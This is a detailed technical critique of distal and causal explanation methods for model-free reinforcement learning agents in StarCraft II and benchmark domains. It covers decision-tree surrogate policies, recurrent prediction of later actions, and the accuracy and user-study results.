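The early version of the paper included a way to choose between several explanations of the same action. It selected the one with the largest total difference between current and optimal values, summed over the head, predecessor and reward variables, on the idea that people most want an explanation of whatever surprises them. With the invented equations above, the explanation for the depot would score 2 for S, 12 for A_n and 6 for each reward variable, or 26 in total. Almost half of the score comes from army size, mainly because armies contain more units than bases contain depots. The score measures how far a path is from its usual values, so a path can score high while adding little to the expected reward.

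The explanation can also get the direction of a difference wrong. If an agent with 12 workers and five depots builds a sixth, the program finds that the current number of depots, 5, differs from the predicted 3. All the printed examples use the word "more", and unless the program checks which number is larger, it will explain that the agent wanted more depots, even though the agent already has more than the program's equation predicts.

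Finally, the real reason may involve something outside the graph. In StarCraft II, barracks cost more minerals than a supply depot, so an agent may build a depot because it doesn't have enough minerals for barracks. Minerals are not among the nine state variables, so the program would still give the same explanation about depots and the goal.

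## Adding a decision tree that imitates the agent's policy

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* argues that because the structural equations model the environment, they can show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. An agent might build a supply depot because of a quirk of its training, and the explanation would still be that more depots help to destroy the enemy. The researchers therefore add a small decision tree that learns to imitate the agent's choices, and take the reasons from it. An earlier version of the paper, Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020), *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave a more practical reason for adding the tree, which was that the equations predicted the agent's actions poorly.

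### Predicting an action from the largest gap

The two motives are connected, because the original method predicts the agent's next action without looking at its policy. The program does the following:

1. For each structural equation, it puts in the current values of the inputs and calculates the variable on the left-hand side.
2. It takes the absolute difference between this prediction and the variable's current value.
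3. It finds the equation with the largest difference and returns the action that belongs to it.

Madumal and colleagues reason that the agent tries to follow the optimal policy and will therefore take the action that corrects the largest discrepancy. They acknowledge that this is an approximation.

With the invented equations from the previous section, and the state used there, the gap is 2 for depots (3 predicted, 1 actual), 1 for barracks (3 predicted, 2 actual), and 0 for the army (22 units predicted and actual) and both reward variables. The program therefore predicts that the agent will build a depot.

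Now suppose the agent has only 19 army units and everything else is the same. The equation for army size still predicts 22, so its gap is 3, and the program predicts that the agent will train a marine. The army has the larger gap only because army sizes are larger numbers than depot counts. The army is 14% below its predicted size, while the agent has only a third of the predicted number of depots.

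The prediction also depends on the units of measurement. A supply depot in StarCraft II provides eight points of supply, so if the designer recorded supply points instead of depots, the gap of 2 would become 16 and the program would again predict a depot.

The algorithm does not put the variables on a common scale. Dividing each gap by the variable's usual spread would remove the dependence on units, but it would also assume that the agent gives equal weight to equally unusual shortages of depots and marines. Whether it does depends only on the policy. Taking the absolute value also makes a surplus count as much as a shortage.

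### Training the tree on the agent's choices

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the agent has more than two barracks. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which specifies an action. Decision trees were also one of the regression methods for the structural equations, where they predicted the value of a variable. The tree that imitates the policy takes the whole state as input and predicts the agent's action.

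The training data are pairs (s_t, a_t) of a state and the action the agent took in it, which the program saves while the agent learns. It samples these pairs as it did the frames for the equations, but it doesn't need the next states. If the agent's policy is already a decision tree, we can skip this step and use the policy itself.

The resulting tree is a surrogate policy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, traces such imitation back to early methods for extracting trees from neural networks, including TREPAN in 1995. Because the pairs saved during training come from earlier versions of the policy as well as the final one, a tree that fits all of them partly imitates less trained versions of the agent. The pairs may also include random moves that the agent made to explore.

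Madumal and colleagues allow the tree at most as many leaves as the agent has actions, which for StarCraft II means at most four leaves and three questions. Without a limit, the tree could become too large to explain anything to a spectator. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, trees with a maximum depth of 15 had about 1,800 leaves each, though they were used for formal verification, where size matters less.

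They add that the leaves "will be the set of actions of the agent", but a cap on the number of leaves doesn't guarantee this. A standard learning algorithm adds the questions that best separate the actions in the data and labels each leaf with the most common action there. Suppose that in 1,000 saved pairs the agent trains marines 600 times, attacks 300 times, builds a depot 90 times and builds a barracks 10 times. If it trains marines in two different situations, the tree may use two leaves for marines and none for barracks, since getting all ten barracks wrong lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. The tree would then never predict building a barracks, and the program would have no path from which to extract the reasons for building one.

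In *ReShap* (2026), a study of interpretable surrogates, one type of agent's recorded play in the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner contained only one distinct action. A surrogate could not learn from such data when the agent would act differently.

### Reading the reasons for an action

In the StarCraft II example, the tree has one leaf for each action. It first checks whether the agent has at most five army units (A_n ≤ 5). If so, it selects between building barracks and a depot by checking whether the agent has at most two barracks (B ≤ 2). If not, it selects between training a marine and attacking by checking whether the agent has at most 18 army units.

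Suppose the agent has four army units and three barracks and builds a supply depot. To answer "why?", the program collects the decision nodes, which are the variables the tree tests on the way to this leaf. These are A_n = 4 and B = 3. It then keeps only those that also lie on the causal chain for the action, which for a depot is

S → A_n → [D_u, D_b]

Only A_n is in both, so the program keeps A_n = 4 and adds the reward variables. The explanation is that the agent built a depot because it has four army units and its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. (The paper's text instead gives B as the shared variable, while its printed example keeps A_n but sets B to 1, for which the tree would build barracks.)

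The definition refers to the "intermediate nodes" of the chain, but the researchers' worked example for barracks also keeps the head variable. If we therefore count every variable on the chain before the rewards, the four actions give these results:

| Action | Conditions in the tree | On the causal chain before the rewards | Kept in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build barracks | A_n ≤ 5, B ≤ 2 | B, A_n | A_n, B |
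| Build supply depot | A_n ≤ 5, B > 2 | S, A_n | A_n |
| Train marine | 5 < A_n ≤ 18 | A_n | A_n |
| Attack | A_n > 18 | none | none |

The filter is meant to remove variables that are causally irrelevant to the action. A tree uses any variable that helps it predict the agent's choices, including one that merely happens to vary with them. But the filter also removes good reasons. In this tree, only the number of barracks separates building a depot from building barracks, and the explanation for the depot leaves it out. A small army is just as much a reason to build barracks as to build a depot. The filter removes B partly because the arrow from S to B is missing. With that arrow, B would lie on the chain for a depot and the program would keep it.

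The result for attacks is worse. The tree contains a sensible reason for attacking, that the army has more than 18 units, but the filter removes it because A_n is at the tail of the attack arrows. Only the goal remains, as in the original method.

Both failures arise because the filter keeps only the conditions that the action influences. Agents often choose an action because of conditions it doesn't change, such as having enough workers or a strong enough army. If the filter also kept the variables at the tails of the arrows labelled with the action, it would restore army size to the explanation of an attack. The explanation of the depot would still lack B, because the only arrow labelled A_s starts from W.

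### Moving a decision boundary to answer "why not?"

For a "why not?" question, the program looks for a small change to the state that would make the tree choose differently. Take the same agent, with four army units and three barracks, and ask why it did not build barracks:

1. The program finds the conditions that led to the depot, A_n ≤ 5 and B > 2.
2. It starts with the condition nearest the leaf, B > 2, and moves 0.01 past the boundary, to B = 1.99.
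3. It puts this value into the state, leaves everything else the same, and runs the tree again. The tree now chooses barracks.
4. It collects the decision nodes for barracks, A_n and B, and keeps those on the causal chain for barracks, B → A_n → [D_u, D_b].
5. It contrasts the actual values with the changed ones and adds the reward variables.

Both A_n and B pass the fourth step, but A_n is 4 in both cases, so Madumal and colleagues report the contrast between B = 3 and B = 1.99. An agent can't have 1.99 barracks, but the tree tests whether B ≤ 2, so two would be enough. A readable answer would be that the agent already has three barracks and would have built another if it had two or fewer.

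This answer is much better than the original method's. It mentions barracks and passes Miller's test for contrastive causes, which the structural equations could not pass. The tree calculates a choice, so anyone can set B to 2 and confirm that its choice is to build barracks.

However, the search's inputs include the action the agent took but not the one the user asked about, so it finds only the actions just across each boundary. For the agent in the example, moving B leads to barracks and moving A_n past 5 leads to training a marine. Neither leads to an attack, which requires more than 18 army units, so the procedure cannot answer "why not attack?".

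Sometimes two variables have to change together. In another of the paper's examples, the agent has ten army units and trains a marine, and the answer to "why not build barracks?" contrasts ten army units with five. This is correct only if the agent has at most two barracks. If it has three, reducing the army to five changes the tree's predicted action to building a depot instead. A simpler procedure would go to the leaf for the action the user asked about and list the conditions on the path to it. For an attack this gives A_n > 18, and for barracks it gives A_n ≤ 5 and B ≤ 2.

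None of these steps uses the structural equations, and the graph provides only the causal chains. When the program changes B from 3 to 1.99, it doesn't recalculate army size, although an agent with fewer barracks would probably also have fewer marines. This is reasonable for a question about the policy, because holding the other inputs fixed isolates the effect of B on the choice. But the agent may never have been in the new state, in which case the data don't show what it would do there.

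One could check this by giving the altered state to the agent itself and seeing whether it builds barracks. The researchers instead measured how often the tree predicts the agent's action in the states the agent actually reaches.

### Task prediction in six domains

Madumal and colleagues compared the tree with the structural equations in StarCraft II and five standard benchmarks. The agent balances a pole on a cart in CartPole, drives a weak car up a hill in MountainCar, picks up and delivers a passenger on a grid in Taxi, lands a spacecraft in LunarLander, and makes a two-legged robot walk in BipedalWalker. The researchers trained each agent until it reached the reward at which its benchmark counts as solved. Then, over 100 episodes, they measured task prediction, which here means the percentage of steps on which a model correctly predicted the agent's next action.

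The equations column gives the best result among linear regression, decision-tree regression and a neural network. The uncapped tree grew until every leaf contained examples of only one action.

| Domain | State variables / actions | Best structural equations (%) | Capped tree (%) | Uncapped tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 / 2 | 86.0 | 96.83 | 97.10 |
| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7 | 88.66 | 86.75 |
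| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 74.2 | 82.44 | 86.19 |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 72.1 | 72.82 | 72.91 |
| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9 | 67.99 | 69.28 |
| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7 | 97.36 | 86.04 |

The capped tree beats the best equations in every domain, by 19 percentage points in MountainCar but only 0.7 in LunarLander. The table reports means without any measure of spread, so the LunarLander difference could easily be noise. The figures for the equations are the same as in the first paper, but that paper lists A2C as the StarCraft II agent's learning algorithm and the later one lists A3C, so it is unclear whether both methods were tested on the same agent.

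The tree's better result is unsurprising because it is trained to predict actions, whereas the equations are trained to predict state variables and the largest-gap rule is then used to infer the action from their output. The comparison supports the researchers' decision to stop using that rule, but it doesn't show that the equations describe the environment badly.

Capping the tree lowers its accuracy by at most 3.75 points in four domains and raises it in the other two. In StarCraft II, the uncapped tree is more than 11 points less accurate than the capped tree and also does worse than all three versions of the equations. The likely reason is overfitting, since a tree that grows until every leaf is pure also fits the noise in its training data, including any exploratory moves.

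The Taxi result also suggests that the training data contain old or random choices. Taxi has only 500 states, so an uncapped tree could store the agent's action in each of them. If the agent always took the same action in the same state, such a tree should come close to 100%, but it reached only 86.19%.

### Continuous actions in BipedalWalker

Both methods have their lowest scores in BipedalWalker. Madumal and colleagues attributed the equations' low score to the domain's continuous actions, and the same explanation fits the tree. The walker has four motorised joints, presumably the four actions in the table, and the agent sets a torque for each at every step. A leaf can output only one option from a finite list, so even if the tree predicts the right joint, it cannot predict whether the push is slight or hard.

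*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) shows the effect of this loss of detail in a simpler task. A decision tree imitated an agent that balances a pole by applying any amount of force to a cart. The tree reduced the agent's smooth output to a few fixed levels of force. It kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, but it switched rapidly between strong pushes, whereas the original agent made fine adjustments.

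So a surrogate can succeed at the agent's task without choosing the same actions as the agent. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) even describes a decision tree that outperformed the agent it was meant to explain, which means the tree must have chosen differently in some states. The relevant measure for explanation is fidelity, which that study defines as the percentage of states in which the two policies choose the same action. *ReShap* also reports fidelity separately from the surrogates' rewards.

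### What the accuracy figures can support

Madumal and colleagues chose a suitable test, since task prediction measures fidelity, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the tree predicts rare actions. With the invented 1,000 pairs above, a tree that never predicts barracks could still be 99% accurate, and a program that always guessed "train marine" would score 60%. The table has no such baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 97.36% in StarCraft II comes from one or two common actions. This matters for "why not?" questions, which are often about actions the agent seldom takes.

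The figures also cover only the states that the agent visited. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from functional equivalence, where two models give the same output for every possible input. The StarCraft II tree is not guaranteed to be equivalent to the agent's policy in this sense. Equivalence can sometimes be achieved for other models, and Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compile a collection of decision trees into a single tree that always gives the same answer. They also showed that checking whether a given tree matches such a collection is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

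A decision tree can match the agent's actions in every visited state and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose that depots and barracks always rise together, as in the invented frames used earlier to fit the equations. A tree that tests whether S > 2 then makes the same predictions on these states as one that tests whether B > 2. The first tree explains an action by saying that the agent has enough depots, and the second by saying that it has enough barracks, but we can't use accuracy to choose between them. The problem is worse for "why not?" answers, which change one of the two variables while keeping the other fixed. This produces states that the agent has never visited and where the trees disagree.

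If the tree were functionally equivalent to the agent, this problem would be solved, since every claim about what the tree would do in another state would also be true of the agent. The tree would still not show how the agent reaches its decisions. A neural network might choose exactly as the tree does by combining all nine variables into a score for each action, without ever representing anything like "more than two barracks". The tree therefore answers only part of the original objection. It describes the agent's choices instead of the merits of an action, but it shows only when the agent makes each choice, while the "because" in the explanation also implies something about how the agent decides.

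The tree's accuracy also provides no evidence that the causal graph is correct. The tree takes all the state variables as input and does not use the graph's arrows, so reversing every arrow in the StarCraft II graph would leave the score at 97.36%. The explanations would change, because the program uses the graph to select which of the tree's reasons to keep. The scores of the structural equations did depend on the graph, since the arrows determine each equation's inputs. With the tree, an error in the graph can remove the agent's real reason from an explanation without making any prediction less accurate.

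## Explaining an action by the later action it makes possible

An explanation based on the decision tree and the causal graph includes some of the conditions behind an action and the goal it serves, but leaves out the actions in between. An agent that builds barracks in order to destroy enemy units still has to train marines and send them to attack. Madumal and colleagues therefore add one of these later actions to the explanation. They call it the distal action, the one that "depends the most on the execution of the current action". To find it, they train a small neural network on the agent's recorded play. But the network learns which action comes next, which isn't always the one that the current action makes possible.

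### Opportunity chains

The idea comes from research on how people explain events. In an opportunity chain, A enables B and B causes C. Madumal and colleagues give the example of an accident in which someone slips on ice that formed from the previous day's storm water. The storm made the slip possible but didn't cause it, since the day could have passed without anyone slipping.

The psychologists Denis Hilton, John McClure and Ben Slugoski described opportunity chains in 2005, alongside four other kinds of causal chain. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* has an everyday example of each:

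| Kind of chain | How the events are connected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A and B together cause C, in either order | Two people each flip a coin and win if both coins land heads |
| Coincidental | A causes B this time, but not in general | A cigarette starts a house fire |
| Unfolding | A causes B, and B causes C | Flipping a switch sends current to a light, which comes on |
| Opportunity | A enables B, and B causes C | Installing a switch lets someone flip it, which turns the light on |
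| Pre-emptive | B causes C, which A would otherwise have caused | A man presses his car's remote, but his wife has already unlocked the door with the key |

Most plans in StarCraft II require the agent to keep making choices. Building a barracks is like installing a switch, which does nothing more until someone decides to use it. In the causal chain for barracks, B → A_n → [D_u, D_b], every step after the barracks depends on another choice by the agent, although the chain seems to unfold by itself when written without its action labels.

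### Distal causes in the past, distal actions in the future

Psychologists call the earlier cause in a chain distal and the later one proximal, so the storm is the distal cause of the accident. Madumal and colleagues instead use "distal" for B, the event that A enables, which is still in the future when the agent has just done A.

Someone explaining an accident looks back from the outcome to what made it possible, whereas a spectator who asks about the barracks wants to know what they lead to. The marines can't have caused the barracks, because they don't exist yet. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "why" meaning "how come?" and "why" meaning "what for?". Physics explains how planets came to be spherical, whereas ball bearings are spherical because their designers had a reason to make them so. A distal explanation answers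 "what for?", which is reasonable for a reinforcement learning agent because training can favour building barracks only through the rewards that come later.

Psychological findings about distal causes carry over only loosely to opportunity chains. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, studied unfolding chains. People tended to prefer the most recent cause when all the events were physical, but they traced the outcome back to the earlier cause when it was a human action. In a second experiment, people's preferences followed their judgements of whether a cause was sufficient for the outcome more closely than their judgements of whether the two varied together. An enabling event is not sufficient for what follows, so the preference for earlier human actions may be weaker in opportunity chains.

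How reliably the present action leads to the later one also seems to matter. In *Explanations in Causal Chains* (Nagel and Stephan, 2016), people observed A causing B and B causing C in a single example of an unfamiliar kind of thing. By default, they judged A to be crucial for C, but they gave it less weight after learning that the same mechanism failed in other examples of that kind. By analogy, "it built barracks so that it could attack" should convince a spectator less if the agent often builds barracks and then loses before it can attack. A distal explanation includes the later action but not how reliably the present one leads to it.

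### What 30 people wrote about the agents

Madumal and colleagues did not rely only on the older psychology. They ran a study with 30 participants, who watched reinforcement learning agents play StarCraft II under one of three conditions:

- a visual description of the agent's behaviour, with no explanation
- explanations based on states and actions, from the earlier method of Khan, Poupart and Black
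- causal explanations from an action influence model

The 30 participants then watched new behaviour and wrote their own explanations of it over eight rounds, producing 240 explanations. The researchers sorted the content of these explanations into nine themes and counted how often each occurred. The two most frequent themes were the agent's actions and the features of its situation. The third was "temporal", which covered references to the agent's future actions. Causal language also appeared in all three conditions, including the one in which participants were shown no explanations.

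One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks". This is a clear opportunity chain, because "so that it can" presents the barracks as making the training possible. But the code only requires a reference to a future action, so "It is building barracks and will then train soldiers" would also count, although it gives only the order of events. The researchers conclude that the data reaffirm the presence of opportunity chains, and the first quotation shows that at least one participant used one. The researchers would have needed a separate code for enablement to find out how common these chains were.

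The counts also depend on the coder's judgement. "It wants to attack soon" could be coded as a future action, a goal or both. Researchers usually check this by having two people code the same texts independently and reporting how often they agree. Neither version of the paper reports agreement between coders, so we can't tell whether "temporal" would also have come third if someone else had done the coding.

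Each participant wrote eight of the 240 explanations, so the explanations are not independent pieces of evidence. Ten people who habitually mention the future could produce 80 references to it by themselves. Some participants had also just read explanations produced by the researchers' method, which may have influenced how they wrote.

Even so, it is plausible that people often explain a move in a strategy game by what comes after it. That is a reason to try giving them such explanations, though they may not learn most from the kind they would write themselves. The researchers tested how these explanations affect users in a separate experiment.

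### How the program finds the later action

If an agent has a model of its world, a program can check the preconditions of each action to find which ones the current action makes possible. A model-free agent has no list of preconditions, so Madumal and colleagues approximate the later, or distal, action by predicting it with a recurrent neural network.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some numbers forward from each item to the next. Here an item x_i consists of a state and the action the agent took in it. In the standard form, the network updates its numbers h by

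h_i = tanh(Wx_i + Uh_{i−1} + b)

where training sets the weights W, U and b, and the function tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1. The researchers' network has one hidden layer of ten units, so in this form h is a list of ten numbers. It is a many-to-one network, which means that it reads a whole sequence and then gives a single output. The procedure is as follows:

1. The program takes sequences of states and actions from the agent's recorded play. Each sequence ends in an action that comes last in a causal chain, which in the StarCraft II match is always an attack.
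2. It trains the network, in batches of 100, to predict "the immediate next action that lies in a particular causal chain".
3. When a user asks a question, the network reads the agent's previous states and actions and predicts a later action, together with its expected cumulative reward.
4. The program adds the predicted action to the explanation only if the action lies on the causal chain of the agent's present action.

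The definition of the result is short. A minimally complete distal explanation is a tuple

(X_r = x_r, X_con = x_con, a_d)

in which X_r contains the reward variables, X_con contains the contrasted variables that the program gets from the decision tree, and a_d is the predicted distal action. The prediction must satisfy a_d ∈ A ∩ A_c, where A is the set of the agent's actions and A_c is the set of actions on the present action's causal chain. For a plain "why?" question, the program adds a_d to the tree's answer to that question instead. The predicted reward does not appear in the definition.

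The description of the training data is unclear about whether the last action of a chain is part of the network's input or the output it predicts. In the formula, the network takes as input everything up to and including the last action, then predicts the action after it. If the chain ends in an attack, the network would predict whatever the agent does once the attack is over. But in the paper's example, the agent trains a marine and the network predicts "attack", which makes sense only if the attack is the output.

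### Which later actions the graph allows

The fourth step depends entirely on the hand-drawn graph. Reading the labels along each chain gives the following possibilities:

| Present action | Causal chain | Actions on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot | S → A_n → [D_u, D_b] | build depot, train marine, attack |
| Build barracks | B → A_n → [D_u, D_b] | build barracks, train marine, attack |
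| Train marine | A_n → [D_u, D_b] | train marine, attack |
| Attack | [D_u, D_b] | attack |

This rule is a sensible safeguard. Suppose the coffee robot buys coffee, goes to the user and delivers it. Going comes immediately after buying, but the robot could have gone there without buying coffee. If we draw an action influence graph for this case, buying changes C, and delivering turns C and L into coffee for the user. The chain for buying includes "deliver" but not "go", so the rule lets us explain buying by the later delivery but not by the trip to the user.

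The same rule can exclude a correct answer if the graph lacks an arrow. A first depot enables barracks, but the graph has no arrow from S to B, so "build barracks" is not on the chain for a depot. The program would leave barracks out even if the network predicted them.

The definition doesn't exclude the present action, which labels the first arrow on its own chain. This is a problem when an agent repeats an action. Under the decision tree's rule of attacking only with more than 18 army units, an agent with ten would first train nine marines in a row, if it lost no units in the meantime. After each of the first eight, the next action on the chain is to train another marine, so the explanation would be that the agent trained a marine to enable it to train a marine. To give "attack" as the later action, the program would have to skip repetitions, and the researchers don't describe such a step.

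### The two answers about training a marine

In the paper's example, the agent has ten army units and trains a marine, and the user asks why it did not build barracks. Madumal and colleagues print the causal answer from the original method and the distal answer one above the other. They differ in two places:

| Part of the answer | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reason | to have more ally units | the number of ally units is below "the optimal number 18" |
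| Later action | none | to enable the attack |
| Goal | more destroyed units and buildings | more destroyed units and buildings |

The distal answer is more informative because a spectator learns from it what the marines are for and roughly when to expect the attack. With the causal answer, the spectator has to work out how a larger army leads to destroyed buildings.

The later action comes from the recurrent network, but the number 18 comes from the decision tree, where it is the boundary between training marines and attacking. A program without any network could therefore have included the number. If people understand the agent better with the distal answer, the reason could be the later action, the number, or both.

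The printed answer also addresses a different question from the one asked. For "why not build barracks?", the program contrasts ten army units with five, but the answer includes neither number and never mentions barracks. It instead refers to an army of fewer than 18 units, which explains why the agent trained a marine rather than attacking. Calling 18 "optimal" is also an overstatement, since it is only the army size at which this agent usually switches from training marines to attacking.

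The claim that another marine enables an attack is doubtful even in this example. An agent with ten army units can already attack. One more marine gives it eleven, which is still too few for it to choose to attack under the tree's rule. The marine contributes to a later attack, but that attack was possible without it.

### Coming next and becoming possible

A distal action is defined as a later action that depends on the current one, but the network learns which action tends to follow. These are often the same action, because agents tend to use what they have just made possible. They differ when the agent prepares for one thing but is about to do another.

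Suppose that an agent with a more aggressive policy has lost its only barracks but still has 20 marines. It builds new barracks. In ten similar situations in its recorded play, it attacked next eight times and trained a marine next twice. The columns on the right show whether each action is available to the agent once the barracks are finished, and whether it would be available if the agent had not built them:

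| Later action | Times it came next | Available with the barracks | Available without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8 of 10 | yes | yes |
| Train marine | 2 of 10 | yes | no |

A network that has learned these frequencies predicts an attack. Attacking is on the causal chain for barracks, so the prediction passes the check. The program's explanation is then that the agent built barracks to enable the attack, but the 20 marines could have attacked without the barracks. The agent could not have trained marines without barracks, so training marines should be the distal action under the researchers' definition.

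Fixing this would require training the network to predict something other than the next action. A larger network or more data wouldn't help, because even a perfect predictor of the next action would give the wrong answer in this case, where the attack is what usually comes next.

### A test of enablement

To test whether A enables B, we can remove A and see whether B is still available. In a game this is quite practical. A researcher saves the match just before the agent does A and continues it twice, once with A and once with A blocked, and then checks in both copies whether the agent could do B. Because the game may involve chance, it is better to repeat this and compare probabilities:

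E(A, B) = P(B available within k steps | do(A)) − P(B available within k steps | A blocked)

In the invented case, E is 1 − 1 = 0 for attacking and 1 − 0 = 1 for training marines. The block has to last for all k steps. If the researcher stops the agent from building barracks at only one step, the agent may build them a moment later, and training marines will seem not to depend on them.

Often no later action passes this test. If an agent with two barracks builds a third, E is 0 because the agent could already train marines. The third barracks may still let it train marines faster, say 12 instead of 8 in the same period. The researchers' phrase "depends the most" allows for such differences in degree, which we could measure by counting how often the agent does B in each copy. "To help it train more marines" would then be a more accurate explanation than "to enable it to train marines".

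If nobody can rerun the game, the stored play may be enough to work out what becomes available after action A. Schulte and Poupart showed that an agent's own data can be used to answer what-if questions about its actions, and their result also applies here. The program would compare states in which the agent did A with similar states in which it did something else. This would need no model of the world, so it would suit a model-free agent. It fails when the agent always does A in a certain kind of state, because there is then no other action to compare with A.

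A positive result would show that A makes B possible, but the word "to" in "to enable the attack" also implies that the agent did A for the sake of B. Madumal and colleagues introduce distal explanations on the grounds that an agent may choose some actions because they enable others. But an agent might build barracks because of an accident early in its training, and the barracks would still make marines available. One could check this by training a second agent in a version of the game without marines. If it builds barracks just as often, marines are probably not why the first agent builds them. This experiment requires a new training run, and its result is evidence about the training process more than about a particular decision.

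### How accurate the predictor is

Madumal and colleagues do not report, in either version of the paper, how often the recurrent network predicts correctly. The table titled "Distal explanation model evaluation" covers six domains, but its percentages are only for the decision tree and the structural equations.

An accuracy figure would also need a baseline, because the network has few options in the StarCraft II graph. After a marine, the only new action on the chain is an attack. After a depot or barracks, the options are training a marine and attacking. A program with no trained network could instead take the variable that the present action changes and read the label on the next arrow. This gives "train marine" after a depot or barracks and "attack" after a marine. It matches the paper's answer in the marine example, and it gives the right answer for the agent that lost its barracks,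 where a good predictor of the next action fails.

Reading labels also has faults. A program that reads the label on the arrow from S to A_n would conclude that a new depot enables training even when the agent has plenty of room for more units. In a graph where several arrows with different labels leave the same variable, the program would also have to choose between them. A network could be useful there because, unlike the labels, it takes the current situation into account. The researchers remark that other models could replace the recurrent network, but they do not compare it with any alternative.

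## What people understood: the two StarCraft II user studies

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations in two experiments. One, with 120 participants, compared causal explanations from an action influence model with a simpler kind and with no explanation. The other, with 90 participants, added distal explanations. In both, people saw explanations of an agent's play and then answered questions about what should happen next in new clips. The biggest improvement came in a task where participants chose their own next action, but the distal explanation may have come close to giving them the answer.

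### The experiment with 120 people

Madumal and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. They divided them evenly into four groups, which received:

- gameplay clips with no explanation
- relevant-variable explanations, from the earlier method of Khan, Poupart and Black, which name a variable that the action is likely to increase
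- causal explanations
- detailed causal explanations, from a graph that also included the agent's atomic (smallest) actions

The clips came from a 22-minute recording of the agent playing against the game's built-in opponent. Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions and had to pass a test on them. They then watched five 15-second clips. During this phase they could ask as many "why?" and "why not?" questions as they liked, and the program showed each answer in words beside the relevant part of the graph.

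For the prediction test, participants watched eight new ten-second clips and chose what the agent would do next. In four, a causal chain from the earlier clips explained the behaviour, but the variables had different values. In the other four, the behaviour was new, but a person could infer it by combining chains from different clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, so the maximum was 16 and someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8.

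The four groups differed significantly overall (p = 0.003). The table gives the mean scores and each group's lead over the two baselines:

| Explanation | Mean score | Lead over none | p | Lead over relevant-variable | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 2.40 | 0.006 | 1.97 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 1.67 | 0.097 | 1.23 | 0.316 |
| Relevant-variable | 8.97 | 0.43 | 0.930 | | |
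| None | 8.53 | | | | |

(The leads imply a causal mean of 10.93, so 10.90 is probably a rounded figure. The paper's text also swaps the two p-values for the causal group. With groups of equal size, the larger difference must have the smaller p-value, as it does in the table.)

A lead of 2.4 points equals about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight. The 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 4.3 points, and its width implies a within-group standard deviation of about 2.8. The lead is therefore almost 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect, although the interval also includes small effects.

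The detailed version was not significantly better than either baseline. But it didn't differ significantly from the ordinary causal version (p = 0.735), so we can't conclude that the extra detail made the explanations worse.

The paper doesn't make clear how many actions people chose from, so it is hard to tell how much the group without explanations had learned. It mentions three options, including "I don't know". If that means two actions plus "I don't know", guessing would earn 8 points on average, and this group did little better. If there were three actions, guessing would earn only 5.3. The means barely moved when the researchers gave "I don't know" no points, which implies that people chose it fewer than ten times in 960 answers.

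The researchers conclude that causal explanations gave people a better understanding of the agent's strategy. The scores support the narrower claim that people who saw these answers and graphs predicted better. The experiment doesn't test the written answers separately from the graphs, and the labels on the arrows in an action influence graph show the order of the actions. Someone who remembers "depot, marine, attack" can predict quite well without knowing why the agent takes those actions.

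Because the designers drew the graph by hand, people may also have learned from it how StarCraft II works, which would help them predict any sensible player. One could test this by giving another group the same graph as a game tutorial, without explaining the agent's choices.

Among people given causal explanations, those who asked more questions did not score significantly higher (p = 0.33). Self-rated experience with StarCraft II did not predict scores either (p = 0.45). The result on questions is slightly surprising if people learned from the answers, but confused people may have asked more questions.

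### Three scenarios and 90 people

For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers added two scenarios of their own, which they built with StarCraft II's units and maps:

- **Adversarial.** The agent plays the usual match with four actions.
- **Rescue.** The agent has five actions and has to find a missing unit and bring it home by aircraft. An armed unit supports the aircraft against enemies.
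- **Collaborative.** A fissure divides the map between the agent and the participant. Together they put up a series of structures that leads to an "elite" unit, which the participant then takes to a base.

Each participant worked through all three scenarios and had a different kind of explanation in each. The paper gives one example of such a combination, shown in the first row below. There were three combinations with 30 people each, so the example determines the other two:

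| Participants | Adversarial | Rescue | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | causal | distal |
| 30 | causal | distal | none |
| 30 | distal | none | causal |

In this mixed design, each participant received every kind of explanation, but comparisons within a scenario were between different participants. The researchers randomised the scenario order.

Participants answered four questions per scenario, choosing one of three actions or "I don't know". Each question was "What will the agent do next?" in the adversarial and rescue scenarios, and "What would you do next?" in the collaborative one.

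The researchers recruited experienced Mechanical Turk workers with high approval ratings. They excluded 16 people who failed their checks, for example by rushing or giving gibberish as the reason for a prediction. Participants earned $8.50, plus $0.50 for each correct answer above ten. The average score was about seven out of twelve, so few people can have earned the bonus.

The next table shows the proportion of correct answers and the p-values from the researchers' z-tests, which compare two proportions:

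| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal | Causal v. none | Distal v. none | Distal v. causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.019 | <0.001 | 0.297 |
| Rescue | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.130 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| Collaborative | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.518 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

(The paper prints the causal proportion in the adversarial scenario as 0.53 in one row and 0.50 in another. The test statistics in both rows fit 0.53, or 64 of 120 answers.)

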